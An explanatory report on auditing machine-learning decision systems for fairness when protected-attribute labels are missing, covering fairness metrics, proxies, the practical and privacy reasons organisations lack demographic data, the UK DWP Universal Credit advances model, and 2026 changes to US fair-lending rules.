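# Auditing machine-learning systems for fairness when group labels are missing or costly

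## What does a fairness audit need to know about people?

A fairness audit checks whether an automated decision system treats groups of people differently. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and city governments to choose which welfare claims to review. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its decision rule from past cases instead of following one written by a person. Anti-discrimination law restricts unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex, age, religion and disability, which are called protected attributes. A system can break that law even if nobody intended it to.

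Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, describe an audit as evaluating a model's performance across subpopulations. Their leading example is a commercial system that guided care for millions of US patients. It predicted each patient's cost as a stand-in for how much care they needed, so it passed over Black patients who were as ill as white patients but on whom the health system spent less. Exposing a fault like this takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but audits are hard because the arithmetic requires facts about people that a working system often doesn't record.

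### The four columns

A deployed system works as a pipeline. An application arrives with its details; a model turns the details into a score, usually an estimated probability; a threshold turns the score into a decision. Some time later, with luck, the true answer comes to light. If the operator keeps a table with one row per person, an audit may need four columns from it:

1. the inputs, such as income, debts and payment history;
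2. the decision, together with the score behind it;
3. the outcome label, meaning the true answer against which to check the prediction: whether the borrower repaid, whether the patient had the disease;
4. the group label, meaning the recorded value of a protected attribute for that person.

The system produces the inputs and decisions as it runs. Outcome labels and group labels have to come from elsewhere, and labeling the outcome for a single record sometimes takes ten minutes of a clinician's time.

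Write D = 1 for a favourable decision, Y = 1 for a person who merited one, R for the score, and a and b for two values of the group label A. The measures that auditors use most are these:

| Measure | Definition | Columns it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap | $\Pr(D=1 \mid A=a) - \Pr(D=1 \mid A=b)$ | decision, group |
| True-positive gap | $\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) - \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$ | decision, outcome, group |
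| False-positive gap | $\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=0, A=a) - \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=0, A=b)$ | decision, outcome, group |
| Calibration by group | $\Pr(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = r$ for every score and group | score, outcome, group |

The approval gap, or demographic parity gap, is the difference in approval rates between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A bank could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in another and still have no gap, as long as the approval rates matched. And a bank that approved exactly the applicants who would repay would have a gap if repayment rates differed between groups. The paper proposed comparing approval rates only among people who merit approval, such as applicants who will repay a loan. The difference between groups in this rate is the true-positive gap, and a system where it is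 zero satisfies what the paper called equal opportunity. The false-positive gap is the difference between groups in approval rates among people who do not merit approval. Calibration requires scores to match repayment rates within each group, so eight in ten applicants with a score of 0.8 should repay in every group.

None of the fairness definitions uses the model's inputs, so an outsider can audit a secret model from its decisions, people's group labels and their actual outcomes. But the audit won't show why a gap between groups exists, because a prejudiced rule and an unequal society can produce identical figures.

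### A thousand loan applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan and that, for once, somebody knows whether each of them would repay.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| Would repay, and approved | 360 | 140 | 500 |
| Would default | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Would default, but approved | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All approved | 390 | 180 | 570 |

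The bank approves 390 of 600 people in group A (65%) and 180 of 400 in group B (45%), so the approval gap is 20 points. Among people who would repay, it approves 360 of 450 in A (80%) and 140 of 200 in B (70%), so the true-positive gap is 10 points. Among people who would default, it approves 20% in each group, so the false-positive gap is zero.

Could the bank get everything to zero? It could approve 20 more good borrowers in B, which would close the true-positive gap. The approval gap would still stand at 15 points. And of the people it approved, 92% would repay in group A and 80% in group B, so a yes would still mean something different in each. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, show why. If p is the share of a group that would repay, TPR the approval rate among repayers and FPR the approval rate among defaulters,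 then the share of approved people who repay is

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}$$

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different p, this fraction must differ between them, unless the bank makes no bad loans or no good ones. An auditor has to choose which measure matters, which is a moral choice that the data cannot determine.

Without the group column, an auditor has only the totals on the right and can compute neither gap. The 570 approvals among 1,000 applicants fit a bank that approves 57% of each group. Even if the auditor knows that A has 600 applicants and B has 400, they also fit a bank that approves 95% of A and nobody in B, or one that approves everybody in B and 28% of A. The 500 approvals among 650 repayers could likewise be split evenly between the two groups or go almost entirely to one.

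If the auditor has the group column but not the outcome column, they can still calculate the approval gap from the approval counts, 390 of 600 and 180 of 400. They can't calculate the true-positive gap, because they don't know how many people in each group would have repaid. If every refused applicant would have defaulted, the bank approved everyone who would have repaid in both groups, and the gap is zero. If all 1,000 applicants would have repaid, the gap is 20 points. Assumptions that differ between the groups can give larger gaps in either direction.

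Lenders never have complete outcome data, because applicants they reject get no chance to repay. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) used the repayment histories of 79,251 loans from a US online lending platform to compare the profit on loans to different groups, and so judge whether the platform priced loans fairly. They acknowledge that this method would not have detected discrimination by a lender that rejected minority applicants at random and then offered fair terms to the rest.

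### Why leaving the attribute out does not help

If group membership is the trouble, the obvious remedy is to keep it from the model. Amsterdam did so with a model that scored welfare applications on 15 inputs, none of them a protected attribute, and sent the high scorers to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigative newsroom's analysis of the model, gives the results. The first version flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. Among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, it flagged 43.88% and 25.86%. To be left alone is the favourable decision here, so the approval gap comes to about 18 points, and the true-positive gap to about the same. (Looked at from the other end, a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake, 39.60% of the time against 33.33%. The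 measures conflict in practice too.)

Hardt and colleagues call removing the protected attribute from a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness". They reject it because of redundant encodings, meaning that other inputs predict the attribute, so the model loses little without it. Recorded information like this is called a proxy when someone uses it to guess a group label. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending.

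A single input may reveal little about a person's group, but as Barocas and colleagues point out, many weak hints add up. Suppose an input averages 0 in one group and 0.2 in another of equal size, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The best guess at a person's group from that input is right 54% of the time. With 100 such independent inputs it is right 84% of the time, and with 400, about 98%. Removing suspicious columns one by one does not solve this problem, because the remaining inputs can together reveal the group.

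An input that reveals little about group membership on average can also identify a few people as members with certainty. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, gives the example of a yes/no input that is "no" for everybody outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. His proposed test therefore measures how much the most revealing value of each input multiplies the odds of membership. A value that multiplies the odds by 19 raises the probability of membership from 50% to 95% if the group makes up half the population, but only from 3% to 37% if it makes up 3%. A fixed cut-off at 95% would rarely flag the inputs that expose small groups.

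Language models can often infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender from a résumé with no name on it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, had models guess both from anonymised résumés. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect classification, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. The languages a candidate listed were enough to reveal ethnicity, and hobbies and volunteering revealed gender. Even when Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave all 620 of their résumés the same language line, nine models recovered the intended background 75.7% of the time from the remaining prose. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model.

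But a model that can infer a person's group does not necessarily use it in its decisions. When Chen and Xiao had the models score the same résumés against a job description, the scores of minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. They add that most of the models shortlisted everyone, which left little room for a disparity. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), however, researchers did find bias when they added a college affiliation to anonymised résumés, either a historically Black institution such as Howard University or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The bias shrank when they suppressed the language models' internal representation of race. So a list of a model's inputs cannot show whether it treats groups differently, and somebody has to measure its decisions by group.

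Blindness can also do harm for the opposite reason, when the inputs reveal too little. Coots and colleagues rebuilt a race- and gender-blind risk model from a lending platform's own inputs. It understated the risk that Black borrowers would default and overstated the risk for women. Returns on the platform's loans fit this pattern. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to women returned 9.1%, against 8.3% for men. In this case, the blind model undercharged Black borrowers for their risk and overcharged women. A second model that used race and gender was calibrated for every group but was almost no better at ranking borrowers by risk overall, so a check on overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

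### Self-identified, perceived and inferred labels

The group column can hold at least three different kinds of information, though so far we have treated it as if each person had one correct entry.

A self-identified label is what people report about themselves. For example, Barocas and colleagues analyze credit scores for 174,047 Americans whose race came from what they had reported to the Social Security Administration. A perceived label is what someone else, such as a loan officer or an annotator looking at a photograph, takes the person to be. An inferred label is a statistical guess from other records. Coots and colleagues had to infer race from names because US law bars lenders from asking applicants about their race for the type of loan they studied.

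A woman may describe herself as Hispanic, look white to a clerk, and have a married surname that suggests a third group. Which label an audit should use depends on how the harm would occur. If the concern is a prejudiced interviewer, the interviewer's impression matters more than her answer on a census form. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, mention the Gender Shades study of facial-analysis software, which classified faces by skin type because racial categories change with time and place and skin type varies widely within each of them. They suggest that dialect may be the better category for software that detects abusive language, though a legal audit could still require the protected attribute itself. They also warn that a weak proxy can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is.

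### Measuring a gap and closing it

To measure a gap between groups, an audit needs group labels only for a sample of past cases. Reducing the gap can require knowing more about people. The correction that Hardt and colleagues devised leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its decisions, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group, so the operator must know every new applicant's group at the moment of decision. Other methods change the training data and need group labels only there.

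After its first test, Amsterdam retrained its model with new weights. Among cases that deserved investigation, the city gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. The difference in wrongful flags between the two groups almost vanished. The city then ran the model on live applications from June to August 2023 and tested it again. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city shelved the pilot that November. A correction that works on one set of cases may fail on the next, so each change to a model calls for a new audit with new labels.

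### Who does the audit

The developer, the organisation that deploys the system, a regulator or an outsider can each carry out an audit, and they start with different columns. A developer may hold outcome labels from training and never see a live decision. The deploying organisation has the decisions. A regulator can work with surprisingly little: Coots and colleagues suggest comparing how often borrowers from different groups default at the same interest rate, since both figures are usually at hand for each loan. (The group labels would still have to come from somewhere.)

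*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) catalogues 438 people and 189 organisations working in or near auditing. It divides auditors into first parties, who work inside the organisation being audited, second parties, whom the organisation hires, and third parties, who are independent of it. Costanza-Chock told Marketplace, in *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, that internal auditors keep their findings from the public and that hired ones almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Independent auditors publish their findings but have the least access to the system.

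European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports data on individual people, so the reporters designed the tests, and the city ran them and sent back only totals for eight ways of grouping the applicants. The reporters had to trust those totals. They saw no sign that the city had sent false numbers, but it could have, and it failed to reproduce its own division of the data into training and test sets. Rotterdam, by contrast, told the same reporters that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

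## Why do production systems so rarely record protected attributes?

Many organisations that want to test their systems for bias have no data on which groups people belong to. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), a paper on estimating fairness from partial records, treats this as usual. The bank in its example knows each applicant's savings and occupation but not their ethnicity.

The best-known evidence on this question comes from two older studies. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then ran an anonymous survey with 267 respondents. Of the respondents who were asked about auditing without individual-level demographic data (69% of the total), 70% said that tools for it would be very or extremely useful. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't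 Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations by video. Most worked for technology companies, and four in five worked in the United States. Almost all of them called access to demographic data a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had gender and age, but outside hiring, healthcare and parts of finance, few practitioners had data on race, and most did not try to test for racial bias.

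Both studies are now old, and Holstein's team sought out product teams already in the news for bias, so their interviewees probably cared more about the problem than most. But newer work describes the same shortage. Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, surveyed 61 AI practitioners in late 2024, and 49% named the lack of comprehensive and accurate demographic data as a difficulty. The sample is small, and half of it had five years' experience or less. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US lending, an industry that has had anti-discrimination duties for about fifty years. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Those teams could estimate race but often had no data on disability or national origin.

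### Nothing in the product needs the field

A lender needs an applicant's income to price a loan, but not their religion. A data scientist told Holstein and colleagues that their team took in whatever data was available, without thinking much about what data it should have. A team like that ends up with the columns its product happens to generate.

Systems record protected attributes when something other than a fairness audit requires them. Andrus and colleagues found that practitioners in healthcare usually had demographic data because clinicians often need it for treatment. In US hiring, companies had race and gender from the forms that employers file with the government. Everywhere else, somebody has to request the data just for the audit and pay for it. Several practitioners said that they had to justify such requests by promising better key performance indicators, the figures by which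 a company judges its products. Fairness work often didn't improve those figures, and when arguments about serving customers better also failed, the company could drop it. In Holstein's survey, 36% of respondents said that their team did not prioritise fairness at all, while 21% said it did so a lot or a great deal. A lawyer at a lender told Black and colleagues that the bank wouldn't do its reviews without the legal risk.

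Privacy rules also discourage collecting protected attributes. Under the principle of data minimisation, an organisation should collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and many companies follow a design standard, Privacy by Design, that builds this in from the start. Andrus and colleagues report that legal teams relied on these ideas even in the United States, and that requests for new data often failed because teams could not show the data was necessary. This is hard for a fairness team to show because testing for bias is exploratory, and the team cannot say beforehand that it will find anything. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also generally forbids processing data on ethnicity and health. Few of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees thought the law ruled out collection, but their companies mostly preferred to avoid the risk.

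Some companies avoided even guessing customers' protected attributes, because customers who used their legal right to see their own data might find the guesses. Of Malik and colleagues' respondents, 62% reported that their organisation anonymised data, and 41% reported bias audits. Anonymisation protects people, but it can also remove details that an auditor would need.

Suppliers have even less access to the data. A company that sells screening software to employers never meets the applicants, and its clients may not be allowed or willing to share their records. Andrus's interviewees described vendors and consultants who built models or gave advice without seeing the client's data. Some used public datasets from similar organisations and sent test cases through the client's system. One worked with a client's staff to diagram how discrimination could enter their process, without seeing any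 records.

Companies that sell software to US schools have a similar problem, because school policies and student privacy law typically stop them from collecting pupils' demographics. A few of the teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed had tried using the demographics of a whole school or region instead, but all of them soon gave up, mostly for lack of time. A practitioner working on tutoring software described a more basic problem with this approach. A school may use the product only with its gifted pupils or only with its remedial classes, so the school's averages would not describe the pupils who use it.

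A company can also keep group data from some of its own staff. At US lenders, the compliance staff who test a model typically have the data but the people who build it don't, so that nobody can slip race into the model. An engineer told Black and colleagues that when a model failed the test, the builders learned only that they had to change it. Another lender gave its builders an automatic tool that estimated bias, but limited how many times they could run it because, a lawyer there explained, a builder with 150 tries could work out the demographic data.

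### What a recorded gap can cost

A company that finds a gap between groups and doesn't fix it may look worse in court than one that never tested for it. A product manager told Andrus and colleagues that lawyers weigh the benefit of testing for bias against the chance that the results leak or surface in litigation. This fear was strongest outside lending, hiring and healthcare, where nobody could say which standard applied or how to fix a gap once it was found. The fear persists, and a lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing where no law requires it can add to a firm's legal risk.

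Fear of liability can also lead a company to accept poor data. One participant from US finance described optional customer surveys with very low response rates. Explaining the surveys' purpose better might have raised those rates, but the participant noted that more reliable data could also raise the institution's liability. The company used the few answers it had only to check figures inferred from other sources.

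Most US lenders estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which turns a person's surname and address into a probability for each racial or ethnic group. Regulators have accepted this method, and Black's team concludes that their acceptance gave lenders a reason not to ask people their race directly. One engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex and saw little point in working out how to test for other protected attributes, because regulators seemed satisfied.

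Bad press can discourage companies from collecting data on protected attributes, or push them to start. A product manager told Andrus's team that their company could not ask users about race because it already had a poor reputation for handling data, and users would ask why it now wanted to know. But a consultant described companies where the public was already angry about biased services. For these companies, doing nothing had become the greater risk, and they began to collect data on a small scale.

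### The question and its boxes

When a company asks people for their protected attributes, many will refuse, and some have good reasons. One social media team wanted to make its search results more diverse, so it asked users whether they would share more demographic information. They said no and asked what the platform would then stop showing them. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes work with an industry team at a Spanish job platform with over ten million candidates. The team worried that asking could damage candidates' trust in the company, and it expected reluctant applicants to leave it with sparse and skewed samples. A few of the practitioners interviewed by Andrus and colleagues were not confident that their own companies would keep such data away from other uses, so the users' suspicion can't be attributed to ignorance.

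Recording a protected attribute also requires choosing its categories. A manager in hiring software complained that the official US employment categories date from the sixties and offer only six options for race and two for gender. Finer categories can also cause problems. One platform had four options for gender, including "unknown" and "custom". Its analyst warned that "unknown" covered both people who had declined to answer and people who had never seen the question, and that "custom" did not mean non-binary. Finer categories also shrink the groups. Five attributes with four values each make 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 100,000 people would average fewer than 100 per combination.

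Demographic categories also transfer poorly between countries. Amsterdam compared applicants of Western and non-Western nationality, a division that would make little sense to a lender in Ohio. A manager at one company said its approach was very US-centred and its understanding of what matters elsewhere was rudimentary. When another company raised demographics with clients abroad, the clients said the subject wasn't important to them. A substantial minority of Andrus's interviewees had shelved work on groups they thought relevant because company policy did not recognise those groups.

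Some protected attributes also change over time. A date of birth stays correct for life, but people change religion, marry, fall ill and recover, and some change how they describe their gender, so an organisation that records these attributes has to keep them up to date. In November 2026 Baroness Lister, a member of the House of Lords, asked the British government how it keeps health information accurate, as data protection law requires, for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026) records the reply that claimants must report changes in their health, sometimes with medical evidence, and staff then update the record. A shop or a streaming service can't make its customers report such changes, and few of them would write in to correct a form they filled in years ago. Among the respondents to Malik and colleagues, only 31%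 said that their organisation regularly updated its datasets.

### A welfare model tested only for age

Universal Credit also shows what happens when most group labels are missing. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. In the year to March 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances, worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model scores the requests for fraud risk, and staff decide on those it marks as high risk.

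The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes the department's own fairness test. The Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, and the department measured only age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. For the rest, it relied on optional equality questions in the claim form. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered the question about it, and the response rate among claimants flagged by the model was lower than that.

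The department looked at three other things it knew about people and explained why none could stand in for a protected characteristic. Two people who claim as a couple may not be married, and a claimant who reports an illness may not be disabled in the legal sense. The department classed nationality as unprotected, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes it.

For each group, the department compared how often the model flagged a request with how often staff then refused a flagged one. The department reads a higher flagging rate as a good result if the model is also right more often when it flags that group. Claimants under 35 fitted this pattern when compared with those aged 35 to 44, but the model flagged other age groups more often and was right less often. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, with no difference in how often staff refused the request.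 The DWP promised to retrain the model and concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. For eight of the nine protected characteristics, it based that conclusion on safeguards, chiefly the final human decision, rather than on any count.

An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, had looked worse. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and that it classed all four as protected characteristics. By 2025 the department was using stricter definitions, under which only age still counted as one.

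The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, asked whether the model used nationality or ethnic origin as risk factors. The department agreed to discuss this only as classified information, so the watchdog could not publish the details. The department is also testing a model that would pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Unless more claimants answer the equality questions, an audit of that model is likely to face the same gap in data.

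### Should organisations collect more?

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that recording protected attributes can hurt the people it is supposed to help. One of their concerns is that the data can misrepresent people. An organisation that guesses people's race, or pays workers to label it from photographs, puts people into groups without giving them a say. Even when people answer honestly, a form reduces a complicated social position to one value. They write that being Black in the United States also means being on the receiving end of generations of oppression.

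A correct label can do more damage than a wrong one, because whoever holds it can use it for another purpose. Facebook faced a backlash when people learned that it had been inferring users' "ethnic affinity". An employer or landlord with the same information could discriminate directly, which victims find very hard to prove in an individual case. In the worst case, a government could use it to target people for violence. For whole groups, Andrus and Villeneuve fear that fairness will become a reason to watch marginalised people more closely, and that the organisation holding the data will also decide what counts as unfair.

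Data on protected attributes can also be used to shift responsibility from the institution to the people the data describes. Andrus and colleagues recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, some critics opposed collecting racial data unless governments committed to reducing health inequality, because they expected the figures to be used to blame poor communities for their own illness. Something similar already happens in lending. An engineer told Black and colleagues that a bank could justify a gap in credit scores between Black and white applicants by saying that Black borrowers had defaulted more often in the past.

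During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but many state and local authorities left it out. Andrus and Villeneuve acknowledge that this hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latinx people were until the data improved. Commercial teams may also miss problems. Of the respondents to Holstein and colleagues whose teams had never found a fairness problem in their products, 80% suspected that they had missed some. Interviewees said that they often learned of serious problems only from customer complaints or the newspapers. Relying on these sources works badly when the people affected don't know how the system treated anyone else.

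Missing labels also suit the institution. Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this to excuse itself from its legal duty, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Andrus and Villeneuve say they don't want to ban demographic data, and the harms they list depend mostly on who holds it and what is done with it. At one healthcare organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the cause was a lack of information in Spanish about the infection. They could fix that, but they would not have found it if someone had deleted the language field in the name of fairness.

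Much of the danger also grows with the amount of data collected. An organisation could limit surveillance and reuse by asking only a sample of its customers, telling them the data is for an audit, and deleting the answers afterwards. These steps would not fix badly drawn categories or stop managers from ignoring the result, which is why Andrus and colleagues advise organisations to decide what they want to achieve, and who has the power to act on a disparity, before asking anyone for this data.

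## What does US law forbid, allow or require?

US rules on collecting group labels vary by industry. A mortgage lender must ask applicants about their race, a car lender generally must not, and an employer may ask as long as applicants are free not to answer. These rules determine which labels an auditor can get. Whether an organisation has much reason to look for unexplained gaps between groups depends on whether it can be held liable for them. The federal government rewrote the liability rules for credit in 2026.

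### A ban on asking, with exceptions

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 originally prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B sets out what the Act requires of lenders. The Federal Reserve wrote it, and in 2011 most of the responsibility for it passed to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

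Section 1002.5(b) bars a creditor from asking about the race, colour, religion, national origin or sex of an applicant or of anyone else connected with the loan, unless another rule requires the information, according to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a bank regulator's guide. The ban does not cover age, so a lender can use dates of birth to test for age bias.

The ban on asking credit applicants their race is meant to keep lenders from using it against them. In 1999 the Federal Reserve proposed letting lenders ask on a voluntary basis, but in 2003 it decided to keep the ban. It feared that some lenders would misuse the answers and that data collected differently by each lender could not be compared. The drawback is that lenders who don't know applicants' race can't tell whether they are discriminating.

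One exception allows a lender to ask applicants about traits such as race and sex for a self-test, a study designed to check its own compliance with ECOA. The lender must tell applicants that they need not answer, that the question serves to monitor compliance, and that the law forbids using the answer against them. To encourage self-tests, Congress provided in 1996 that if a test shows a probable violation and the lender takes steps to correct it, regulators and applicants can't use the results to prove the violation. This protection, in section 1002.15, covers only information that the lender created for the test and could not have found in its loan files. A survey of a sample of borrowers may therefore qualify, but a statistical analysis of past decisions, which is how most model audits work, does not.

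### Where lenders have to ask

CFPB (2017) describes two duties that override the ban for mortgages. Section 1002.13 of Regulation B requires lenders to collect applicants' demographic details for certain loans secured on a home, and Regulation C, which implements the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, requires many lenders to report similar details to the government. Congress added race and sex to those reports in 1989 so that regulators and the public could look for discrimination. If someone applies in person and declines to answer, the loan officer must record their ethnicity, race and sex based on appearance or surname. Mortgage records therefore mix self-identified labels with perceived ones.

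Small-business lending is slowly moving towards the mortgage model. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires lenders to collect data on applications from small businesses, including those owned by women or minorities. Congress wanted the data to help enforce fair-lending law and to show where such businesses lacked credit, according to *CFPB Narrows Section 1071 Rule, Reshaping Coverage for Small Business Lenders*, a summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons. Applicants may refuse to answer, and lenders must, where feasible, keep the answers from the staff who decide on the loan.

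The CFPB finished a rule to carry out this law only in 2023, and on 1 May 2026 it replaced it with a narrower one. Lenders must start collecting data in January 2028 and reporting it in 2029, nearly two decades after Congress passed the law. The new rule excludes merchant cash advances (a form of finance repaid out of a shop's sales), very small loans and farm loans (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). It also drops the requirements to provide the price of the loan, the reason for a refusal and the finer categories of race and ethnicity. Auditors will be able to compare approval rates between groups but not interest rates, and will have less information about why a gap exists.

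The earlier rule would also have treated a low response rate as a sign that the lender was discouraging answers. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* reports that a low rate no longer automatically counts as such a sign, though lenders must still have procedures reasonably designed to get responses. A lender that would prefer not to have the data therefore faces less regulatory risk when few applicants answer.

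### The end of the effects test

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that changed what counts as discrimination in lending. Until then Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, which it called the effects test. Disparate impact is liability for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. The idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma for jobs that did not need one, and so kept out Black workers.

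In the loan example, the bank approved 65% of group A and 45% of group B. Under the effects test, a refused applicant from B could use that gap to begin a discrimination claim. The bank could answer that its scoring served a legitimate business need, such as predicting default, but it could still lose if another method would have met that need about as well with a smaller gap. Lenders therefore had a reason to measure the gap and to look for models that reduced it.

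Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the effects test does not apply. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people on that ground. The gap between A and B might still be evidence of intent. Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that statistics alone could never prove intent, but the agency left that question to the courts.

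The rule did not amend the ban on asking in section 1002.5, and the official commentary still refers to the exception for self-tests. But another exception has narrowed. Lenders running special purpose credit programs, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, may ask about a characteristic that determines eligibility. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to determine eligibility, so they can no longer ask about those characteristics for this purpose.

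### The argument over the statute

ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed grounds, but it is disputed whether that phrase covers results or only motives. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, giving great weight to the words "otherwise make unavailable", which describe an outcome. The CFPB treats the absence of such words from ECOA as nearly decisive. The Federal Reserve had based ECOA's effects test on congressional committee reports, one of which cited *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB replies that a committee report cannot add to a statute what its text leaves out.

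Part of the 2015 decision supports the critics. The Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers property transactions such as mortgages. That section's wording resembles ECOA's and doesn't mention outcomes. The CFPB responds that the section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intent mattered, whereas ECOA's exemptions all excuse deliberate distinctions. Critics also point out that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which seems to imply that some violations aren't. The CFPB reads this as a scale from recklessness to malice, which is possible but not the most natural reading.

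By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, and two have assumed without deciding that such claims exist. The agency gives these rulings little weight because none of the courts examined the statute's text closely.

One industry group that supported the rule wrote that lenders already have every incentive to lend to anybody who will repay, and other supporters complained that examiners measured disparate impact inconsistently. The CFPB added that uncertainty about group effects can deter lenders from trying new methods, including AI models that might extend credit to more people. Opponents, who sent most of the roughly 64,500 comments, answered that intent is very hard to prove, especially when a model makes the decision. A machine-learning model has no motive, and the people who built it may never have thought about race.

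*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a National Consumer Law Center press release, supports the critics' case with housing figures. Lenders refuse applicants of colour more often than white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes, and the gap in home ownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022. These figures show that disparities persist, but they are weaker evidence about this rule, because mortgages are the part of the market where disparate-impact claims survive under another law.

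### Who is challenging the rule

Two lawsuits are under way. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the non-profit Rise Economy filed one in Washington on 27 May 2026, together with two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS sells statistical analysis to clients such as banks, and SolasAI develops software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026), so both have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case runs, so it took effect on schedule. Written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

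The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts filed the other suit in that state on 29 October. They too want the court to stop the changes, including the new limits on special purpose credit programs and on claims that a lender discouraged people from applying.

### What a lender still has reason to test

The CFPB expects lenders to save time and money that they now spend on "creating, testing, validating, and auditing models" for disparate impact. It also expects little harm to borrowers, because other laws will still restrain lenders. A consumer group objected that these forecasts conflict, because lenders will save little if other laws make them keep testing, and large savings would mean that borrowers had lost protection. The CFPB replied that the rule allows savings but doesn't guarantee them. It had no data to estimate either the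 savings or the harm.

For mortgages, the reasons to test are much the same as before. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't change that by amending a regulation, because it rests on a Supreme Court decision. Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such claims, since Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directs them to stop using disparate impact as far as possible, but private plaintiffs and state authorities still can. The Act also covers advertising, and was the basis of the case over housing advertisements that Meta settled in 2022.

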